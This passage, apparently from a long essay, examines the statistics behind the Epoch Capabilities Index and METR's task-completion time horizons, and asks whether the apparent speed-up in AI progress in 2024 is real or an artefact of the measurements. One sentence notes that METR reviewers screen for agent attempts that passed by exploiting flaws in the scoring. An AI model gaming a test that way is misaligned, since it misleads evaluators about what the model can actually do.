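| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The index estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly, by finding the values that together come closest to reproducing all the scores. This joint fit links models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, so that a score of 88% puts a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. Model C takes only the hard one and scores 88%. B is then 20 points above A, and C is 20 points above B, so C is 40 points above A. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2 instead, C would be only 10 points above B. Errors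 in the estimated slopes of newer benchmarks therefore change the apparent distances between newer models.

The first version of the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It used no release dates or training compute, so the index's steady rise over time was not an assumption of the method.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch now assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as on an interval scale, but this is true only because the equation assumes a logistic curve.

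### The curve that sets the intervals

The curve σ is the link function, and a different one would give different distances between the same scores. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. With the logistic link, the step from 50% to 88% is 2.0 times as large as the step from 27% to 50%. The ratio is 1.9 with a probit link, which uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. It is 1.4 with a complementary log-log link, p = 1 − exp(−e^x), which approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%. A fourth option is a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

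| Link function | Step from 50% to 88%, relative to 27% to 50% | Step from 95% to 99%, relative to 50% to 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 10 |
| Probit | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Clipped straight line | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The links give similar results in the middle of the range but very different ones near the ends. The available scores don't show which is right, since Ho and colleagues fitted both the logistic curve and the clipped line and found that they explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation, respectively.

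In principle, data can show which link function fits best. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that chess organisers replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But detecting the difference took very large numbers of games between mismatched players. AI benchmarks provide much less evidence at scores near 0% and 100%, where lucky guesses and faulty answer keys also distort the results.

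Replacing the logistic curve with another one on every benchmark would probably not change the overall rise of the index much. Most models have a mid-range score on at least one benchmark, and all the candidate curves are close to straight lines in that range. Whether every benchmark has the same curve matters more.

### Equal slopes and free curves

The Rasch model, the strictest version of item response theory, gives every item the same slope, so one more point of capability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every item. It is the Bradley-Terry model behind Elo ratings, with questions as opponents. When it fits the data, it yields an interval scale of log-odds.

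Epoch's benchmarks have different slopes. Ten index points add 0.8 to the log-odds of success on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI, so an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in log-odds. The two curves also cross, which makes ARC-AGI the harder benchmark for a model at 140 and the easier one for a model at 150. Additive conjoint measurement can derive an interval scale from order alone, but it requires the order of difficulty to be the same for every system. The index doesn't meet that requirement, so its intervals depend on the assumed shape of the curves.

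Mokken scaling, at the other extreme, drops the doubtful assumption and allows every item its own curve, of any shape, as long as the curve never falls. Let p_b(C) be the curve for benchmark b. If an analyst replaces every capability C with f(C), where f is any increasing function, and every curve with p_b(f⁻¹(C)), all the predicted scores stay the same. The data therefore determine the order of the models but not the intervals between them.

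Epoch's equation lies between the two. It allows slopes to differ but requires every benchmark to have the same logistic shape once shifted and stretched. There is good reason to doubt this, because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark have a difficulty of 130, the other half have a difficulty of 170, and each has a logistic curve with a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 120 scores 6%, one at 140 scores 44% and one at 160 scores 56%. The first 20 points of capability add 38 percentage points and the next 20 add only 12. No single logistic curve has that shape, and an analyst who fits one will see progress slow and later speed up even though capability is rising steadily.

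Lewis also describes an odd consequence that Joel Michell noticed. If every test had a perfectly sharp threshold, with weaker models always failing and stronger ones always passing, the results would rank the models but not show how far apart they are, because the intervals come entirely from partial success. One reply is that a sharp pass or fail contains less information than a graded chance of success. That is right if the partial scores reflect ability, but not if they are mostly noise.

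### The evidence for a break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration, such as one that might follow if AI took over AI research. They simulated capabilities that began rising faster in a certain year while benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. They fitted the index to the simulated scores, drew a line with one bend through the best models' results, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. With realistic noise, they detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months. Epoch AI presents the method as a possible early warning of rapid AI progress.

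In simulations without any acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that a doubling had happened by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The simulations also don't cover cases where the character of the benchmarks changes at the same time as the models.

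When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was an increase by a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold increase they had chosen as their threshold. Including data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7.

Epoch AI later examined the break using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the index. The best line with one bend rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, 1.85 times as fast. It fitted clearly better than a straight line, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. In the middle 90% of the results, the speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and the break fell between March 2023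 and August 2024. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential.

In Epoch's published scores, only six of the 17 records came before the break. The slower slope is based on those six, which don't follow a steady line.

| Period | Best score at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | 109.0 (GLaM) to 125.8 (GPT-4) | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 to 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.4 |
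| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127.3 to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 17 |

The frontier rose quickly up to GPT-4, hardly moved for 13 months and then rose quickly again. On these figures, the 2024 speed-up looks at least as much like the end of a pause as the start of an unprecedented pace. But the earliest scores are very uncertain. GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch warns against relying on estimates from before 2023.

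The time each model held the record shows the pause without requiring an interval scale. GPT-4 held it for almost a year, the longest run on the index according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No record set between April 2024 and the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 lasted four months. But these durations depend on how often companies release models. A company that splits one large improvement into ten small releases sets more records without making faster progress.

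The frontier has kept rising since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. It is also 24 points above GPT-5's score from about 15 months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year.

### Four metrics and eight curves

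Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the speed-up more broadly, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that an AI can complete), a combined mathematics index, and an index based only on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). Between them were a line with one possible bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and four smooth accelerating curves.

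A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the error over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is called expanding-window validation. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolated between record-setting models so that a cluster of releases would not look like faster progress.

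Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact shape of the growth.

An initial jump could also explain why the earlier analysis estimated a break five months before the first reasoning model in Epoch's data, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. That release date falls just outside the estimate's 90% range. The earlier analysis required the two segments to meet, and if the data contain a jump, a fitted line that has to stay connected will tend to start climbing before it.

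WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

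### Benchmarks that changed with the models

Reasoning models were new in 2024, and researchers also published many new benchmarks around that time, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis argues that the index may have tilted towards what the new models did especially well, so that a steady rise in ability would look like an acceleration.

Suppose models' knowledge improves by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15. Old benchmarks depend 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning, so scores on them reflect progress of 7 points a year (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15). New benchmarks have the opposite weights, so scores on them reflect progress of 13 points a year. An index that moves from the old benchmarks to the new ones would rise 1.86 times as fast, even though neither ability has sped up.

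Models appear to differ in more than one ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They also cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham in which two factors explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to the index, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

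Lewis's own evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, so they separate models of similar capability more sharply. A steeper slope doesn't by itself create a false acceleration, because the fit divides by the slope when converting scores into capability. But if the newer tests favour the strengths of the newer models, scores on them will spread out quickly, and this may appear in the fit partly as steeper slopes and partly as larger gains in capability. Steeper slopes could therefore be a sign of the tilt.

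The fit can also underestimate the slopes. Epoch's original method included a small penalty on large values. Without that penalty, Lewis finds that the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. If that is right, a fit that makes them only 1.5 times as steep stretches the gaps between newer models by about a third. Dividing the measured speed-up of 1.85 by 1.33 would leave about 1.4. This estimate is crude because the penalty also applied to the capabilities, but it suggests that the penalty alone doesn't explain the break.

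The limited overlap between old and new benchmarks is a deeper problem. Suppose all the old benchmarks were informative only below 127 and all the new ones only above it. An analyst could then double every distance above 127 and halve the slopes of the new benchmarks. The predicted scores would be nearly identical, but the later pace of progress would be twice as high. Only benchmarks that are informative on both sides of 127 can rule this out, and only if their curves are logistic on both sides. The estimated size of the break therefore depends on this logistic assumption, which is the hardest one to check.

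Lewis also questions whether the other measures corroborate the index. The mathematics index combines an older, less discriminating benchmark with several newer, more discriminating ones, and METR's task collection combines short tasks with longer ones that seem to discriminate more sharply. All three measures might show a speed-up in 2024 because their designers moved to harder reasoning tests at about the same time, so their agreement does not rule out a shared error. WeirdML, a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, is the only measure that shows no speed-up, as Lewis's explanation would predict.

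Lewis says this pattern is consistent with the explanation but far from proving it. The newer benchmarks may really discriminate more sharply between models, in which case the fit is correcting for this as it should. Most of the models in the data are also recent, so the oldest and easiest benchmarks contain many scores close to 100%, which can make their slopes look shallower than they are. Lewis also had to look up some benchmark release dates by hand, and the choice to divide the benchmarks at the start of 2024 was arbitrary.

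### What a correlation of 0.97 protects

Lewis concedes that the choice of link makes little difference to the broad picture. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of the index. Since ranks reproduce the general shape without containing any information about distances, another reasonable link would too. So it is fairly safe to say that the frontier rose a long way between 2022 and 2025 and that the rise was spread over many releases.

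The correlation between the index and the ranks does not show that the break is real, because two series can correlate strongly even if only one of them bends. A series that rises at a constant pace correlates at 0.99 with one that doubles its pace halfway through, and at 0.97 with one that triples its pace at that point. Two scales can therefore agree as closely as the index and the ranks do while one shows a threefold acceleration and the other shows none.

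### Epoch's defence and other replies

Epoch AI says the index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about may not be linear in index points, but a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, which is designed to measure a broad ability useful for many tasks.

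The comparison with IQ is apt, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. Test designers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 because of the curve they chose, not because of a discovery about intelligence. People's impressions of AI models don't clearly support a linear scale either. In an extended version of the fit, Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the early estimates are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but if we discount impressions that conflict with the scale, we can't use other impressions as evidence for it.

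A better argument for the index is that it explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon better than most single benchmarks do. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly rise stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. They also checked whether companies were inflating the index by training for well-known benchmarks. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that companies advertise than on others, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference could easily be due to chance.

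These results support the order of the models and the average rate of progress, but they don't address the objection about the break, because dropping benchmarks at random leaves the same mixture of old and new ones. Epoch also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software, but these don't test the objection either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they take their benchmark slopes and difficulties from the general index, so they all rise at the same overall pace and can't show whether one field has sped up more than another.

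*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) introduced a fitting method that accounts for uncertainty better than Epoch's earlier one, by producing a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch still assumes that the logistic curve is right for every benchmark, so the ranges don't include uncertainty about that assumption, which matters most here.

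In the comments on Lewis's essay, one reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. That may be true of the researchers, but Epoch's FAQ still says that slopes indicate the speed of progress. Another reader pointed out that temperature had the same problem. Thermometers based on different materials agree at their two calibration points and can differ in between, yet physicists eventually arrived at a common scale. Lewis accepts the parallel and thinks AI measurement could follow the same path, since researchers can rerun and modify AI models in ways they can't with people. But AI has few equivalents of the fixed points physicists used, such as freezing and boiling.

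A third commenter asked for concrete tests and proposed three:

- refit the index with other link functions and see whether the speed-up survives;
- score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it did;
- let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.

Lewis expects the speed-up to survive a new link and to shrink only a little if models are scored on older benchmarks, and so would not treat its survival as proof. If the speed-up disappeared under any of these changes, that would be strong evidence against it. All three tests are worth running because they use existing data. Lewis also weakens the objection by conceding that an index that tilts towards reasoning may be measuring what matters, if the most important work depends more on reasoning as models become more capable.

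### A test that could settle the dispute

The most informative reanalysis would give the same questions to models released before and after April 2024, since the index may compare models that were tested on different questions. Some questions would resemble the older benchmarks and others the newer ones, and the analyst would track progress on the two kinds separately. All the questions should be newly written, because published ones may be in recent models' training data.

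The comparison should also include two series of models at different levels, such as the overall frontier and the best models with downloadable weights. A bend caused by the scale should appear at the same score in both series, while a real speed-up across the field should appear in both at about the same date.

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough version of the second comparison. The best score among downloadable models rose from 109.0 in February 2023 to 120.9 in April 2024, or about 10 points a year. It then rose to 145.3 by July 2025, or about 19 points a year. The pace nearly doubled at around the same time as for the overall frontier, but at a score about six points lower. This is only weak evidence against a distortion at one fixed score, because the scores are uncertain by more than six points. It also doesn't exclude Lewis's explanation, since both series moved to the new benchmarks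 at about the same time.

With fixed questions, if both series sped up in 2024 on both kinds of question, neither the scale nor the choice of benchmarks could explain the speed-up. If they sped up only on the newer kind, the acceleration would be real but confined to reasoning, and its size in a general index would depend on how much weight the index gives reasoning. If they sped up on neither kind, the 2024 break would be a result of how the index joins its benchmarks.

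## METR's task-length measure of AI agents

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability in human working time, which readers can understand without learning a special scale, as they must for the Epoch index. An AI agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, however long the AI takes. Minutes form a ratio scale, so one time horizon can be twice another. But twice the task length isn't necessarily twice the ability, and people mostly use METR's graph to judge how fast ability is growing.

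### How METR computes a horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times under similar conditions, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

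For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(t).

Here t is the human time in minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are zero at 50% success, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% success they are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

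OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those figures imply an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 completes 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks that take people equally long but vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

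The 80% horizon also adds less information than it seems to. METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If an agent improves only on tasks it rarely completes, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR reported that the time horizons of leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

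In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The revision changed the apparent pace of recent progress.

| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both task sets show faster growth since 2024. The doubling time for the whole period is 1.8 times the doubling time since 2024 on the old tasks, and 2.2 times on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original pace. It predicted that growth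 would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. This soon became a problem because the best models were reaching the longest tasks in the set. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The results also became more sensitive to how METR analysed them. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for older ones. METR's results page has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

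METR published another update in November that added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both tests are relevant to whether AI can do research, but a time horizon based only on tasks that a program can score would not reflect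 either result.

### From 293 minutes to 719

METR's graph is available with a linear or a logarithmic axis, and progress looks very different on each. Lewis, whose essay also questions the Epoch index, illustrates this with two successive Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. The step between them on a linear axis is 426 minutes, so if every added minute represents the same gain in ability, this one release was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

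On a logarithmic axis, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which is large for ten weeks but plausible. The linear axis gives similarly odd results for older models. Lewis calculates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas by Epoch's method it was 1.6 times as large.

The confidence intervals are too wide to put much weight on the 426 minutes in particular. But if each extra minute is an equal step of ability, then whenever a horizon more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds all previous progress combined. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to reject the assumption, though an intuition about the size of a step is weak evidence for any particular alternative.

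Lewis also offers a reason why the logarithm of time may be closer to ability. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability).

Suppose each step of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by ten, so that four tasks one step apart take 1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes and about 17 hours. If an AI's ability rises by one step a year, its time horizon will grow tenfold a year. The horizon would grow exponentially because of how long people take over harder tasks, even though the AI's ability rises steadily.

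Lewis draws on research showing that human response times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that differences in ability act as multipliers. One person might take half as long as another on both easy and hard questions. METR's own data also support this, since different people's times on the same task vary by multiples.

Difficulty has no agreed unit, so "exponential in difficulty" needs independent support, which the multipliers between people's completion times could provide. If the ratio between two people's times is the same on every task, then the logarithm of time is the sum of a number for the task and a number for the person. Additive conjoint measurement is a way to test for this structure, which would make log time an interval scale of difficulty for people. But the ratio is not always constant. METR's engineers were about ten times as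 fast as outside testers on tasks taken from METR's own code, and they presumably had no such advantage on code they had never seen. The scale would also describe difficulty for people, and tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI.

### The case for counting hours

One could instead argue that task length in hours matters in itself, whatever it indicates about intelligence, because employers pay for labour by the hour. If an AI that can do two-hour jobs is worth twice as much as one that can do one-hour jobs, then exponential growth in the horizon means exponential growth in the AI's value.

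But a horizon measures the length of a single task, not the total amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of an AI could do them in parallel. Suppose a manager divides a 64-hour project into pieces as long as an AI can handle, then checks each piece. The manager makes 64 checks if the AI has a one-hour horizon, 32 if it has a two-hour horizon, and 16 if it has a four-hour horizon, so each doubling saves half as many checks as the one before. If the project can't be divided, a longer horizon doesn't help until it covers the whole project.

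The value of a longer horizon therefore depends on how easily the work can be divided, and need not grow in proportion to the horizon. The little direct evidence fits this. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from roughly 20% slower to roughly 20% faster. The later estimate comes with many caveats.

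### Whose working time?

Any horizon also depends on the speed of the people METR timed. If they had taken twice as long on every task, every horizon would have doubled, but the doubling time would have stayed the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

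METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make its measured doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias. Suppose three tasks would take an average engineer 1, 10 and 100 hours, but the people METR timed took 1, 8 and 64. An increase in the horizon from 1 to 100 hours would then be measured as an increase from 1 to 64. Progress would seem about 10% slower than it was, and a measured doubling time of 5 months would really be about 4.5.

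An error of this kind is a power transformation, which a log-interval scale allows. If nobody can rule it out, the doubling time is uncertain, but a change in the doubling time is still meaningful as long as the same power applies across the whole range.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula includes the further assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. On that assumption, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is exactly as hard for an AI as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could take any rising shape the data favoured, and used the same spline for all the AIs:

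log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t).

The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

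Such a flat stretch can make the horizon rise suddenly with no change in the pace of progress. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except that the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes add only one unit in total. An AI whose ability rises by one unit every six months would take six months to go from 1 minute to 2, six more to go from 2 to 32, and another six to go from 32 to 64. METR's graph would show a brief surge followed by a return to the normal rate. The actual effect is milder, but Nguyen and Fithian find that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ very little in their chances of success at any task length.

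Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on data they had not used to fit them. They split METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. For comparison, they used a version of METR's method that gives every AI the same β, because it had beaten METR's usual version on 11 of the 12 scores. Both of their own models beat this version on all 12 scores. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these AIs fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

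Their more elaborate model also estimates each task's difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, all of an AI's attempts at a task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Running an agent six times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

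The same model gives each AI an ability, α, measured in log-odds, as in the Rasch model. When Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched these abilities to fit METR's logarithmic graph, the abilities matched METR's published estimates almost exactly, and more closely than the improved time horizons did. This is probably because METR's curve uses an AI's results on all the tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on the AI's estimated ability, though it does affect how that ability is converted into minutes.

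METR's logarithmic graph is therefore better evidence about ability at METR's tasks than about exact task lengths. A straight line on it means that the log-odds of success rose at a steady rate, and a steeper line means that they rose faster. The graph thus provides an interval scale despite the flat stretch and the choice of human testers, which makes the logarithmic axis better than the linear one for reading ability. But the interval scale depends on Nguyen and Fithian's untested assumption that a single ability and a single difficulty describe the results well enough.

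### The seam between short and long tasks

Lewis suspects that the assumption fails where METR joined two task sets. The shortest quarter or so of the tasks are single steps of software work from a set called SWAA, and most of the rest are longer projects from a set called HCAST. The share of tasks that the best models complete started to rise faster in 2024, when it passed about 25%, which is also where the tasks change from SWAA to HCAST. Lewis argues that HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, so a steady rise in ability would look faster once models reached them.

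Making each step more reliable should improve an AI agent's log-odds of success more on long tasks than on short ones, because every step of a long task has to work. If reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95% and errors are independent, the log-odds rise by 0.75 on a one-step task and by 1.02 on a ten-step task, which is over a third more. METR's formula has no term for this difference.

Lewis also found that better results can lower the horizon. Opus 4.6 failed some short tasks, and changing those failures to passes in the data lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. An agent can therefore do at least as well as another on every task and still get a lower horizon, so the horizon isn't reliable even for ranking models with such close results.

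In its 2025 paper, METR checked for a problem where the two task sets meet. It fitted the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA tasks, extended it backwards, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. That supports the long-run doubling time but doesn't show whether the pace changed in 2024. The spline doesn't show this either, because it lets difficulty vary freely with task length but still assumes that a unit of ability adds the same log-odds of success on every task. A fit that let this increase differ between the two task sets would test Lewis's explanation directly. If the bend disappeared in that fit, METR's graph would no longer support the 2024 speed-up in the Epoch index.

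### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Companies have begun to publish horizons for their own internal tasks, and these are far shorter than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with METR-style horizons at 80% success. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch index. For matched models, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

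METR's measurements could still be right despite a gap of this size. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR had already applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

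The 80% threshold widens the gap too. One objection Naam answers is that some internal tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible for any AI, whatever their length, because the necessary information is missing. An AI must then succeed at 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this reduces the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the AI would have no 80% horizon.

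Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This slower growth challenges METR's trend more than the size of the gap does, because impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by a constant factor without changing its doubling time. If the slower growth continues, automatically scorable tasks will have given a misleading picture of progress at ordinary work. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's pace, and the extrapolation from the Epoch index adds its own error.

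### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, which would make the line curve upward even on a logarithmic graph. The scenario *AI 2027* included such a curve. A steadily shortening doubling time would be one sign of this growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would produce much the same figures. In the discussion that tdo started, a commenter pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, so the horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months.

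Past data can't determine which curve future horizons will follow. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the January 2026 data. All four fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

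One theoretical argument is that longer tasks may need few new skills. An AI that can manage a month-long project already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, so a two-month project might be only slightly harder. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, f would flatten out at long task lengths. They think it equally possible that f gets steeper, and METR has very few tasks long enough to tell. If f does flatten, the horizon will rise sharply while ability rises at its usual pace, as in the example of the stretch from 2 to 32 minutes.

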